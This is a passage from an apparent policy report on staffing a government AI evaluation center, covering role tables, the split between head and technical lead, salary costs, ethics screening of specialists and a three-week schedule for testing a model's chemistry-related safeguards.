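| Technical lead, who decides whether the testers tried hard enough | Permanent official | Term employee | Leaves with knowledge that the center needs to challenge contractors |
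| Contracting officer, who accepts or rejects outside work | Permanent official | A contracting officer shared with other NIST offices | Less time to learn the work |
| Four engineers, who adapt the tests and attack the safeguards | Term employees | Contractor's staff | Can start within weeks under a standing contract, but may own shares in the developer |
| Chemist, who judges whether the answers would work | IPA assignee from a university | National laboratory scientist | May already have a clearance, but the Energy Department's projects come first |
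| Benchmark writers | Contractor | Partner under a research agreement | Charges nothing, but the center cannot order delivery by a fixed date |
| Software engineer, who maintains the testing system | Term employee or contractor | Tech Force manager on leave from an AI company | Brings current skills, but must not see rivals' test data |
| Second testers, who repeat part of the work | FFRDC staff | Another contractor | May have developers among its customers |

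The head and the technical lead need to be different people. The head answers for the finding and deals with the department, the White House and the developer. The lead reads the logs and can ask for another attempt without also having to defend the center's budget. Using a contractor as technical lead might fill the post sooner, but the head would have to rely on the contractor's judgment that a low score reflected a weak model rather than a weak test.

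The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, the head, the lead and the four engineers would cost about $2.1 million, or a fifth of the center's regular annual budget, not counting the chemist or any contractors.

The center has to do nearly all the preparation before the model arrives. An IPA agreement or a task order can take longer to arrange than the test takes to run, so the center would need the chemist's agreement signed and the benchmark finished by then. Ethics officials would check each person's shares, past employers and funding against a list of likely developers. They would need a substitute for every specialist who might be disqualified from testing a particular model.

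When the model arrives, the engineers run the benchmark and start looking for ways around the safeguards. The chemist marks the answers without knowing the developer's own assessment. By the third week, the technical lead decides where the team needs to try harder, and the FFRDC repeats the tests whose results matter most. The head then writes the finding and records any disagreement among the testers, so that an official deciding on a restriction can see it.

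Staff from AI companies are the hardest to place on this team. A reservist from a rival developer could improve the testing software but should leave before the model arrives. The center might let someone who recently worked for the developer and has sold all their shares spend a week advising on how the model uses tools, but keep them out of the decision on whether the test was thorough enough.
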